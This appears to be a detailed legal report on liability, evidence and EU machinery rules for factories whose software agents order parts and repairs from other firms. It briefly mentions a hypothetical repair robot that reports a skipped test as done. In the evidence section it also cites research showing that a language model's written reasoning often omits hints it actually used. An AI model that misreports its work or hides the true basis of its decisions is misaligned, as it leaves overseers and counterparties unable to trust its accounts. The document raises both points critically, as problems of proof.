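For most of these losses, an insurer pays before a court decides anything. The accident insurance pays the technician, and C's liability insurance handles the claim over the broken leg. A's machinery insurance may pay for the cell, and A's business interruption insurance may pay for the idle days. The insurers can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, and they can wait longer for it than an injured technician can.

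Liability policies have gaps that matter for deals between machines. German policies usually exclude the cost of performing the contract, so B itself would have to pay for the right spindle. Policies also commonly exclude contractual penalties. If A's agent can accept jobs from other firms, A's insurer may not know that A has started to offer machining services.

The new product liability act gives firms another reason to check their insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, an article on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten (2026), warns that commercial firms may face new risks and gaps in their cover, and urges insurance brokers to review existing policies. Brokers benefit from such reviews, but the warning is plausible for software firms, whose policies may cover financial losses but not the injury claims they now face.

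Germany does not generally require manufacturers to carry product liability insurance. The new act makes the EU representatives of non-EU manufacturers liable themselves, and the Bundestag asked the government to examine compulsory insurance for them and to consider a privately funded compensation fund. The request is not legally binding.

### Should operators pay without fault?

After the reform, the technician has strong rights against E and F and weaker rights against C. Lawmakers have considered closing this gap several times.

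In 2019, a working group of Germany's state justice ministries examined "robotic law". Its report, published by Justiz NRW (2019), distinguishes autonomous systems from self-learning ones and discusses the approval of vehicles and medical devices at length. According to the Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“*, the group assumed that in those two fields autonomous systems would reach the European market in the foreseeable future but self-learning ones would not. It therefore saw no need to fundamentally reform liability law. That conclusion was reasonable for machines that behave as they did when the authorities approved them, but it gives little guidance on a factory robot that changes its route after delivery, a case the group had not set out to study.

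In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems should have to carry insurance and pay up to two million euros for death or injury, even when they were not at fault. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, opposed this in *Haftung für Systeme Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020). It argued that liability should depend on what a device does and how dangerous it typically is, not on the technology inside. The keeper of a car, for example, is liable whether it runs on diesel, petrol or electricity. Bitkom also thought that existing rules already covered autonomous cars, drones and cleaning machines.

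The comparison with cars is a good argument against a special rule for AI, but a weaker one against strict liability for operators. A heavy robot that drives among people is dangerous in much the same way as a car, whether or not it learns. C also profits from the robot and can insure against the accident more easily than the injured technician can.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI. Courts could have ordered the operator of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If someone had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach had influenced the system's output. Businesses could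 have used these rules too.

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Industry associations had argued that the new product liability rules and the EU's AI Act were enough, and that a third set of rules would add cost and uncertainty before anyone had experience with the other two. Axel Voss, the German member who steered the proposal through the European Parliament, criticised the decision and warned that the law would remain split among 27 national systems of fault liability.

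The proposal's withdrawal matters most to the technician when the robot has no defect and C used it carelessly. The product liability directive does not help against a careless operator, so the technician has to prove the carelessness under ordinary national law, often with logs that C holds. In Germany, a suit against the robot's manufacturer may uncover those logs, but only if the technician can first show that a defect is plausible. The proposal would have changed less for A's business losses, because most of A's claims arise from contracts and it did not cover contractual claims. Some scholars would go further and make all the firms behind a network of machines share the loss, an idea from the debate over harm for which nobody is clearly at fault.

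## How can the cause be traced and proved when several machines were involved?

The injured technician and factory A both have to show what several machines did, and much of the evidence is on computers that belong to other firms. Legal presumptions of defect can help the technician's claim against the robot's manufacturer. But A, as a company, has to build most of its case against supplier B and repair firm C from whatever records exist.

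### What the records have to contain

Suppose A's lawyers want to find out how a spindle that can withstand only 12,000 revolutions per minute got into a cell that runs at 18,000. The invoice shows little more than the part and the price. To reconstruct the agreement, the lawyers need material that is spread across several firms.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
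| Identity of each agent, its digital key and the firm behind the key | Whose message was it? | Sender and recipient |
| Every message in its original form, with the times of sending and receipt | Did A's agent state the speed, and what did B's agent confirm? | Sender and recipient |
| Rejected offers and refusals | Which alternatives did the agent have? | A |
| Versions of the software and of any learned model | Can an expert repeat the decision? | A, B, or the firm that supplies the model |
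| Sensor readings behind the request, with calibration dates | Was the old spindle really failing? | A |
| Limits and settings in force at that moment, and who entered them | Did the agent follow its instructions? | A |
| Outside data as they stood that day | Were the failure rates of the repair firms correct? | The online directory |

Firm D lost to C by only 240 euros, and without D's rejected offer nobody could work out that the failure rates decided the choice. Such offers are easy to overlook because nothing came of them. Past settings can also be lost, since many programs store only the current value. If a manager raised A's spending ceiling in April, a copy of the settings from June would show the wrong ceiling for an order placed in March.

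The machines' clocks may also differ. If B's acceptance had to arrive by 22:14:10, A's log might show it arriving at 22:14:31 while B's log shows it leaving at 22:14:05. Either the message took 26 seconds or the clocks differ, and whether a contract exists may depend on which explanation is right. A framework contract can avoid the dispute by specifying which clock counts.

Even a log with no missing entries omits some events, because a machine records only what its sensors and programs register. Kacianka and Pretschner therefore accept the testimony of human witnesses as evidence alongside log files. They also single out events that somebody recorded but the machine missed. For example, A's shift plan might show that the technician was due to change a lamp above the walkway at 23:10, but C's robot had no access to the plan. Only comparing the plan with the robot's log would reveal the omission.

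Kacianka and Pretschner write that converting all the events from such sources to a common format is nontrivial. They also warn that investigators can never assume they have every account, because people and firms may lie or forget. In their example of the Uber accident, it was easiest to prove what the safety driver did and much harder to establish what the company did and when it knew of the problem. A's lawyers would have the same trouble with C. The robot's route is in its log, but the date on which C's managers heard about earlier near misses may be in an e-mail or may not have been recorded.

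### Separate logs and a shared ledger

Each firm can keep its own log, which is cheap and can include internal details that the firm would not show to anyone else. But the firm can also edit its log, and a judge will take this into account. Two logs that agree are still good evidence if the firms had no reason to help each other.

Signed messages are a considerable improvement. If B's agent signs its confirmation with a digital key, A can produce the signed copy, and B can hardly claim that A invented it. The parties may still dispute who used the key. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to bind the holder of an eBay account to a sale that, she said, her husband had offered without her knowledge. The court held that even if she had protected her password badly, that was not enough to bind her. The attribution clause for signed messages, mentioned earlier, would prevent this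 dispute.

A shared ledger goes further because no single firm controls it. A typical one works as follows:

1. When an agent sends an offer, a program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the text of the offer and the fingerprint of the previous entry.
2. Every participating firm stores the entry and its fingerprint.
3. If A later changes the price in an old entry from 4,800 to 3,800 euros, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so do all the later ones. A's copy no longer matches the copies at B and C.

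The protection comes from different parties holding copies of the ledger. If the operator of the online directory ran all the computers that store it, the operator could recalculate the whole chain, and the ledger would be little better than the operator's own log.

Firms often combine ledgers with smart contracts. *Vertragsgestaltung beim Einsatz von Smart Contracts zur Automatisierung von Lieferbeziehungen* (Schnell and Schwaab, 2021) describes these as the use of software to make, perform and enforce contracts automatically. For instance, a program might release C's payment as soon as the cell reports normal vibration. *From Formal Symboleo Specifications to Secure and Interactive Smart Contract Code* (Alfuhaid, 2026) distinguishes the blockchain, which safeguards the integrity of the data, from connected devices, which support the monitoring. The ledger therefore protects a reading only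 once it has arrived.

| Disputed point | Separate logs | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| B denies that its agent confirmed the spindle | A's copy is strong evidence if B signed it | The entry shows the confirmation and its place in the sequence |
| A changed a price afterwards | B's copy shows the difference, if B kept one | The copies no longer match |
| C's robot skipped part of the test but reported it as done | C's internal log may show the omission | The ledger contains the false report |
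| A vibration sensor was loose | A's maintenance records may show it | The ledger contains the wrong reading |
| D lost because of a wrong failure record | A's log shows the figure, if A saved it | Nothing, unless A's agent entered its inputs |

To find out whether the sensor reading was true, someone needs evidence from outside the ledger, such as a second sensor, a calibration certificate or the old spindle. A would be wise to keep the spindle instead of letting C's robot take it away for scrap.

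A ledger can also reveal too much, because C can read D's prices if the agents enter every offer in full. Firms can instead enter only the fingerprint of an offer and keep the text themselves. D can then produce the text later and show that it matches. This fails if D has deleted the text, because nobody can reconstruct it from the fingerprint.

Under the EU's 2024 reform of its rules on electronic identification, courts presume that the records in a "qualified" electronic ledger, run by a provider under official supervision, are intact and in the right order, but not that their contents are true. For two firms with a framework contract, signed messages and careful logs will probably be enough. A ledger is more useful where many firms that don't know each other deal through one marketplace and would otherwise have to trust its operator's records.

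### From records to an accountable firm

Records show what happened, but they do not by themselves identify who must answer for it. Kacianka and Pretschner connect the two with a formal definition of accountability. Their model contains components, such as a sensor or a control program, and the people and firms behind them. It also contains the accounts each person or firm holds and the steps each could take to change a component's behaviour. A firm that holds an account of a component and could correct that component is responsible for it, in the sense introduced earlier, and is accountable for any event the component caused.

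They adapted this definition from a scheme for assigning roles in organisations, and they compare it with two others. In their version of the social-science definition, a component is answerable to whoever built it or can correct it. In the psychological definition, a component is accountable if somebody might evaluate its actions. C's robot would meet this last definition as soon as C kept a log that its staff could read. The organisational definition is the most useful after an accident because investigators can use it to trace an event to a firm.

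In the model of the Uber accident, Uber set up the car's video, lidar and ultrasonic sensors and its control program, and Volvo supplied the chassis. The accounts are the black box, a video and the driver's testimony. The model can also list other machines that keep their own logs, but that list is empty here, so the example does not show how well the method would handle a dispute among A, B and C.

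Under this definition, a firm that kept no records of its agent would not count as responsible, because it would have no account of the agent. Courts cannot accept this, and German judges may draw conclusions against a party that has destroyed evidence.

Accountability then depends on which component caused the event. In the 2018 paper, a reasoning program or a person reading the logs identifies that component. Under this approach, the cause may remain unknown, and a procedure is needed to settle disagreements if there are several candidates. A structural causal model can supply a method for finding the cause, and the two researchers have used such models in later work on accountability. The model has a variable for everything that could have been different, and an equation for how each variable depends on the others. The logs supply the actual values, and the equations then show what would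 have happened with other values. Investigators can also check the equations against the logs. If the model predicts that a part arrived on 5 June but the gate recorded no lorry, something is missing from the model.

### A line that either of two errors would have stopped

Suppose A's assembly line needs 400 shaft seals on 8 June. On 1 June, A's agent orders them from dealer B but mistakenly asks for delivery on 18 June. B's agent confirms that 400 seals are in stock, although B has none and new seals take three weeks. On 8 June the line stops. If B's agent had reported that it had no seals, A's agent would have ordered them from another dealer, still for delivery on 18 June.

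The model needs three variables. W is 1 if the date is wrong, F is 1 if the stock report is false, and S is 1 if the line stops on 8 June. The equation is S = 1 if W = 1 or F = 1, and S = 0 otherwise.

| Date from A's agent | Stock report from B's agent | Line on 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Right (W = 0) | True (F = 0) | Runs |
| Wrong (W = 1) | True (F = 0) | Stops |
| Right (W = 0) | False (F = 1) | Stops |
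| Wrong (W = 1) | False (F = 1) | Stops (what happened) |

The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have occurred but for the act in question. The line would still have stopped if only the date had been right, because B had no seals, or if only the stock report had been true, because the other dealer would have delivered on 18 June. By this test neither error caused the stoppage, so under Kacianka and Pretschner's definition no firm would be accountable for it. That cannot be right, since the line would have run if both agents had worked properly.

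The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that can handle such cases. Slightly simplified, the version they published in 2005 has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a possible situation, perhaps with some other variables changed, in which the outcome depends on the supposed cause. If the supposed cause stays as it was, the outcome must still occur in that situation.
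3. The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

If the date is right (W = 0), the line stops when B's report is false and runs when it is true, so the false report is a cause. The same reasoning with a true report (F = 0) shows that the wrong date is also a cause.

In 2015 Halpern simplified the definition so that other variables may be held only at the values they actually had. Correcting either error alone would not make the line run, because the other would remain, but correcting both would. The cause is therefore the pair, and each error is part of it. For A and B this gives much the same result as the earlier version, since both errors count. Halpern and Hana Chockler have also proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. Here each error gets one half. This figure should not be used to divide the bill,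 because it takes no account of how careless anyone was.

A more detailed model gives a different answer. Let N be 1 if B's warehouse has to send seals in time for 8 June, which is true only if the date is right. Let E be 1 if the warehouse goes to the shelf and finds it empty, which requires N = 1 and F = 1. The line stops if N = 0 or E = 1. In reality, N and E were both 0, because nobody at B had a reason to go to the shelf before 8 June.

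With E held at 0, its actual value, correcting the date changes N to 1 and the line runs, so the wrong date is a cause by itself. Correcting B's report changes nothing, since N remains 0. Under both versions of the definition, the wrong date is now the only one of the two errors that counts as a cause, and only A is accountable.

B's lawyers will therefore prefer the detailed model, and A's lawyers the simple one. A can object that holding E at 0 while correcting the date creates a strange scenario where B's warehouse must send seals it does not have but never finds the shelf empty. B can reply that its warehouse was never involved and that it had promised nothing for 8 June. Warehouse logs can confirm that nobody went to the shelf, but not whether the model should include that step.

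German courts already depart from the but-for test when each of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm, and treat both as causes. They are more reluctant to do so when one act caused the harm and the other would only have caused it later. Choosing between the two models is therefore close to choosing between these legal categories, and an expert who presents only one model has made part of the judge's decision. Even if B owes nothing for the stoppage, A can reasonably demand an explanation of the false report before its agent orders from B again.

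### The simulated trial

Courts have had few chances to decide such questions, so the German project Industrie 4.0 Legal Testbed staged a lawsuit. According to Fraunhofer ISST's *Legal Testbed*, the project ran from May 2019 to April 2023 with funding from the economics ministry. Two Fraunhofer institutes, Saarland University and the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security in Bochum took part. Fraunhofer IML's *Industry 4.0 legal testbed* describes two simulations, one of machines organising the transport of goods across companies and borders and one of software agents controlling production. The partners used blockchain and smart contracts and asked, among other things, how to verify services that machines provide on their own.

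Borges, who led the legal work, had planned mock trials from the outset to produce exemplary judgments. He devised a case about contracts that machines had negotiated and concluded without people, with as many open questions as possible, as Saarland University's *Labor für KI-Recht* (2024) explains. Real judges, lawyers and expert witnesses conducted the trial over several months before the fictional Regional Court of Südlingen, with expert reports and disputes over the burden of proof. Florian Conradi, a judge at Frankfurt's Higher Regional Court, presided. The project took more than 1,000 hours of work and produced several hundred pages of documents and several hours of film. The court scheduled its judgment for 28 June 2024 in a room of Frankfurt's local court.

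Saarland University's *Study uses simulation to predict how smart contracts might be handled* (2026) describes a dispute over automated contracts on online platforms, where machines negotiate, complain about defects and trigger orders or payments. It also announced a public presentation of the results in Frankfurt on 18 March 2026.

Both announcements appeared before the events they advertise, and neither gives the facts of the case, the claims, the experts' findings or the ruling. The Fraunhofer project pages do not report the outcome either, and the final report *Industrie 4.0 Recht-Testbed* covers only the work of the Bochum institute, so it is unclear who won or how the judges distributed the burden of proof. The trial therefore cannot yet serve as guidance on either point.

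The mock trial would be of limited use as a precedent because its judgment binds nobody and its organisers decided which evidence would exist. In a real dispute, a log may be missing, or an employee may have overwritten the model. The 2024 announcement describes contract performance on a blockchain as safe from manipulation. This is true of the stored records, but a loose sensor or a robot that reports a test it never ran can still supply false data. The trial's main value is probably that judges and technical experts had to conduct such a case from start to finish. Borges thought in 2024 that a real one was at least about a decade away.

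Under ordinary German rules, the burden of proof may decide these disputes. The repair firm must prove that its work is sound until the customer accepts the repair; after that, the customer must prove the defect. Suppose C's robot reports the spindle as fitted, and cell 1's agent confirms one second later. If this confirmation legally counts as A's acceptance, the burden moves to A before anyone has looked at the cell. The terms between the firms, or the directory's terms, could state that an automatic confirmation only acknowledges receipt.

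A would still have some help, because German courts expect a party to explain facts that only it can know. C would therefore have to describe what its robot tested and at what speed. If C gave no details, the court could treat A's version as admitted.

### When a learned model chose the partner

A's agent compared the two repair offers with a formula, so an expert can recalculate the result exactly. Now suppose A replaces the formula with a neural network, trained on past repairs, that gives each offer a score. Its inputs also include the firm's size and reply time. C scores 0.71 and D scores 0.64. An expert with a copy of the network and the inputs can repeat the calculation and change one input at a time. If D's score rises to 0.74 when its reply time matches C's, D lost the job because of its slow reply. A purchasing manager could not answer such questions as reliably, because a person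 cannot repeat a decision with one fact changed and no memory of the first time.

Many explanation methods work in roughly this way, either by varying the inputs or by dividing the score among them. They have several limits:

- They show how the network responds to reply times but not why. Perhaps large firms answered quickly and also did good work in the training data, or perhaps the link was chance.
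- If large firms nearly always reply quickly, a large firm with a slow reply hardly occurs in the data. The network's score for such a firm may be meaningless, and two methods can divide the credit between size and speed quite differently.
- Changing one input at a time can miss overdetermined choices. If D's small size and its slow reply would each have been enough to lose the job, correcting either leaves D the loser, and the expert may wrongly conclude that neither mattered.
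- They do not show whether D would have repaired the cell better than C.

An expert can get around the third limit by changing inputs together, though each added input doubles the number of combinations. The expert can also run the network on a thousand earlier bidding rounds and count how often small firms win with the best offer. This could reveal a pattern that somebody at A should have noticed, though it would not explain D's rejection.

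Agents built on large language models can also give written reasons for their choices, but these reasons are further model output and may not match the process that led to the choice. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but A's lawyers should test any written reason against the offers and the settings.

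All these tests require the version of the model that made the choice. EU machinery law requires records of certain safety decisions, but it does not require A to keep the history of its purchasing agent. Firms therefore mostly set their own storage periods. Under German law, claims over a defective repair of a machine normally expire two years after acceptance, so a default setting that deletes logs after 90 days deletes them far too soon. A should keep the messages, the settings and a copy of the model for at least those two years, and its contract with the model's supplier has to allow this.

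## What must be shown before a learning machine may be sold, used or rearranged?

Contract and liability rules mostly matter after machines have dealt with each other, but European machinery law applies earlier, because a manufacturer has to show that a machine is safe before selling it or putting it to use. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and contains the first EU machinery rules written for machines that learn. Dealers may still sell machines that reached the market under the old directive, so the robot that firm C bought in 2025 stays outside the new rules unless somebody rebuilds it.

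Like the product liability directive, the regulation covers safety, not bad bargains, so the relevant behaviour here is what cell 1 does while another firm's robot reaches inside it.

### Who checks the machine

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment that covers the machine's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It removes hazards where it can, adds guards against the remaining ones and warns users of whatever risk is left. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the machine's compliance, and attaches the CE mark. It must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

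For some products, a notified body has to check this work. A notified body is an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved.

| Product | Who assesses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the regulation's lists | The manufacturer | An ordinary machining cell |
| On the second list (Annex I, Part B) | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body | A scanner with fixed rules that detects people |
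| On the first list (Annex I, Part A) | Always a notified body | A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the robot |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a machine built to them meets the legal requirements they cover.

The first list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a manufacturer builds such a system into a larger machine, the notified body has to assess only that system. Suppose firm E releases a new model of C's robot in 2027. A laser scanner with fixed rules stops the robot when a person comes near, and the navigation software learns which routes are fastest. E can argue that the software only saves time and that the scanner protects people. Then no notified body examines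 the software that later learns to cut across the walkway. That is reasonable if the scanner works on every route. But if E relies on the software's map to keep the robot away from people, the software has a safety function, and E needs a notified body.

It is less clear whether a model counts as self-evolving if it learned everything before delivery and no longer changes. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on the two categories of learning systems. An official guide is also being written, and one of the subgroups working on it deals with AI, according to the draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for CE marking, expects the guide to be published in the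 fourth quarter of 2026, only weeks before the regulation applies.

The standards are late too. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry, explains that the Commission wants to carry over most of the existing ones. But in April 2026 the Commission had not yet issued its first decision citing standards under the new regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, adds that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the regulation. The delay matters most for products on the second list, whose manufacturers have to pay a notified body if there is no suitable standard. The Commission could later move learning components from the first list to the second, because the regulation's reasons for putting a product on the first list include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks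 of a new technology.

### Limits, logs and supervisors

The risk assessment for a learning machine must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine from acting "beyond its defined task and movement space". It must also prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the change comes from the machine's own learning or from its staff. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

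The protection the movement space provides depends on how the manufacturer defines it. If E limits the robot to marked lanes, the shortcut across the walkway is not allowed. If E defines the space as any level floor, the shortcut is allowed, and the technician relies on the scanner for protection. A wide definition makes the robot easier to sell, but E has to assess many more situations.

The defined task also limits what one machine can do at another's request. Suppose E designed the robot to lift parts of up to 25 kilograms, and C's sales agent accepts a job from factory A that involves lifting a 60-kilogram vice. The contract may well be binding, but the robot's controls must still prevent the lift, and C will probably be in breach. C could avoid this by entering the 25-kilogram limit in the robot's capability description.

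Machines must keep two kinds of records. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its decisions, and the data must remain available for one year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. Under the regulation, both serve only to prove compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request, so they are of limited use to an injured person. If the robot hits the technician in March 2028, the data on that decision may be gone by April 2029, although German law normally allows three years for a claim, counted from the end of the year. E might also argue that the data are only for authorities, but under the new product liability rules a court can order E to disclose relevant evidence. The technician's lawyer should ask for the data immediately. Even then, the one-year record may show why the scanner did not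 stop the robot but not why the navigation software chose the walkway.

Autonomous mobile machines have to work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. Where relevant, they also need a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor can only use it to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. They can do this only while they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, but the machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

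For C's new robot, somebody at C must therefore be able to see A's hall at 23:00. The robot's cameras could show it, but A may not want another firm filming its production. The two agents would have to agree on this before the robot sets off.

### Machinery leaves most of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own requirements for high-risk AI systems, including requirements on risk management, training data, records, accuracy and human oversight. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification* explains that, under the act, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and if it must undergo third-party assessment. The learning camera system in the first table would meet both conditions.

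Until July 2026, these requirements were due to apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Little of the Act applies to products in Section B beyond the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final provisions. Instead, the Commission must write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts itself under powers from the European Parliament and the Council. The new text must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

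| Period | What the manufacturer of a learning safety component has to meet |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 directive, which has no specific rules on learning |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the notified body, the movement space and the logs |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same, plus the AI requirements in the delegated act |

Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by two more. The Commission would therefore have to finish by the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. It has already launched a proposal, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in August 2026.

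In the meantime, authorities will presume that a product built to harmonised standards written for the AI Act meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. That helps only once those standards exist, and their delay was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus also clarified that an AI system has no safety function if it serves only to improve performance or automate a task, so cell 1's purchasing agent is normally outside the high-risk category. However, a component can qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives an example from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, in which a program that improves combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning,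 a scheduling agent might count if a wrong decision could send a robot into an area where people rely on there being no robots. The guidelines were only a draft, and the agent would be high-risk only if it also met the second condition, assessment by a third party.

### The dispute over the change

Manufacturers' main argument for the change is that the old arrangement required two assessments. The maker of an anti-collision system, for example, would have had to comply with the AI Act for its component and the Machinery Regulation for the machine, each with different definitions and standards. EUROGIP expects that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need two separate assessments.

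The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because the AI Act already allowed firms to build its checks into their existing risk and quality management. The supply of testing organisations, known as notified bodies, is probably a better argument. They need a designation under the AI Act to assess high-risk AI, and the member states were slow to set up the system for granting it.

Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation make the workers' case in the Social Europe article. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations on matters such as training data and quality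 management, and that voluntary standards cannot replace those obligations.

The example is a little unfair to the regulation, which will require a notified body to assess a learning brake and a one-year record of the brake's safety decisions. But Ståhl and Romani are right that the regulation gives neither the driver nor a safety representative access to that record, and that it contains little on the quality of training data.

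Their complaint about a two-year gap is weaker, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. Machinery therefore loses no time compared with them. But the requirements for lifts will apply automatically in August 2028, while those for machinery will depend on whether the Commission has finished its work and on what it writes. EUROGIP also says that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated act.

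### Is a visiting robot part of a new machine?

All these assessments depend on the manufacturer knowing what it is assessing, but service requests create combinations of machines that no manufacturer has seen, such as cell 1 with C's robot reaching into it.

The Machinery Regulation treats several machines as one, called an assembly, if somebody has arranged and controlled them to work as an integral whole "in order to achieve the same end". The assembly then needs its own risk assessment, declaration and CE mark, even if each machine already has one. The 2006 directive used the same definition, and the criteria in the Commission's guide to it were a common function, a common control system, and a connection close enough that the machines need a joint risk assessment. Whether the machines in cell 1 form an assembly depends on the kind of visit.

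| What happens during the visit | Is it an assembly? |
|---|---|
| The cell shuts down and its power stays locked off while the robot changes the spindle | Probably not. The robot does what a visiting technician with tools would do |
| The cell turns the new spindle slowly while the robot holds a sensor beside it, and each controller waits for the other's signals | Possibly. An error in one can make the other dangerous |
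| The robot stays for a month and loads the cell between repairs | Probably yes. The two now produce parts together |

In the second and third cases, someone has to be the manufacturer of the assembly. Under the regulation, a firm that makes machinery and puts it into service for its own use is a manufacturer, so A is the obvious candidate. A could object that it built nothing and only bought a repair. C might be the better candidate if its engineers wrote the program that links the two controllers. The firms can agree on who does the paperwork, but an authority would probably still look at who combined the machines.

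Timing is an even bigger problem. The manufacturer must finish the assessment before the assembly starts work, but A's agent accepts C's offer late in the evening and the robot arrives an hour later. A would therefore have to assess the possible combinations in advance. Six cells, eight repair robots in the directory and three kinds of repair make 144 combinations, which would take 72 working days at half a day each. A would also have to repeat some of the work after every major software update.

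Assessing the connection instead of each pair would take much less effort. A could write conditions for any visiting robot, such as that it must stop when the cell's emergency stop operates, stay below a certain speed and carry its own scanner. A would then check each of the six cells and eight robots against these conditions, for a total of 14 checks. Parts of the regulation already work this way. Manufacturers must design a machine so that connecting another device to it does not create a hazard, and where machines are meant to work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

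This method misses hazards that exist only in a particular pair of robot and cell. One robot's gripper may fit between the door and the frame of cell 4 and crush a hand, while the other cells have wider doors. A would still need to look for such pairs, perhaps by trying out each type of robot once with a person present. It could then tell its agent to book only robots that have passed.

The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly treat AI systems with a joint purpose as a single system, including agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. It works when one provider designed the split, but A's and C's agents have different providers, neither of which planned the combination.

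### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

Machines also change after delivery. Under the Machinery Regulation, whoever carries out a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in an assembly, the duties cover only that machine. A modification, physical or digital, is substantial if:

1. the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
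2. it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk; and
3. the machine therefore needs either new guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

| Change to cell 1 | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| C's robot fits a spindle of the original type | No, the cell's manufacturer planned for replacements |
| C's robot fits the 12,000-rpm spindle, the cell runs it at 18,000, and the casing could not contain the fragments | Probably, if the cell needs a stronger casing |
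| The same spindle, but the controller limits it to 12,000 | Probably not, because the cell is slower but needs no new protection |
| A removes a fence so that robots can enter, and connects a light curtain to the safety controller | Yes, unless the manufacturer planned for this |
| The cell learns a faster cutting sequence within its limits | No, the manufacturer had to consider such learning before the sale |
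| A retrains the cell's learning camera system on its own recordings | Only if this makes the camera less reliable and the cell needs further protection |

The second and third rows involve the same wrong part, and which row applies depends on a setting in the controller. In the second, C becomes the manufacturer because its robot carried out the change, although A's agent ordered the work and B's agent recommended the spindle. C might not find out until an inspector asks for the risk assessment. If A's own robot had fitted the spindle, A would be the manufacturer. Whichever firm is the manufacturer has to declare on its sole responsibility that the cell complies with the regulation.

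If the cell learns something dangerous outside its limits, the fault probably lies with the original manufacturer, who should have made this impossible. So a firm like A has good reason not to disable any limits that came with the machine.

A job can be dangerous even when the machine has not been modified. Cell 2 might accept an order to machine magnesium, whose fine chips burn easily, using the same tools and program as for aluminium. The sales rules offer little help here because the machine is unchanged, so safety depends mainly on the employer's duties. Under the EU's directive on work equipment, employers must provide equipment that suits the work and is safe to use. Where safety depends on how a machine is installed, they must also have it inspected after installation and after each assembly at a new site. A should therefore have a safety specialist approve a list of materials, and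 should set the agent to refuse all others, because nobody will carry out a new risk assessment in the time between two messages.

### Robot standards and the United States

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, assigns responsibility for combinations to the integrator, who builds the robot into a particular application and assesses the result. The 2025 revision, the first since 2011, keeps separate parts for the robot's manufacturer and the integrator, and incorporates most of an earlier specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. It now refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that moves gently becomes dangerous when its gripper holds a blade. The driving base of C's robot comes under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks.

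The division suits a robot that does the same job for years. When agents choose the job, the tool and the hall overnight, no integrator reviews the application unless A or C has assigned someone to do so. The standard is voluntary. In the EU, it helps prove compliance with the Machinery Regulation only if the Commission cites it. China has based its own national robot safety standards on earlier editions of ISO 10218.

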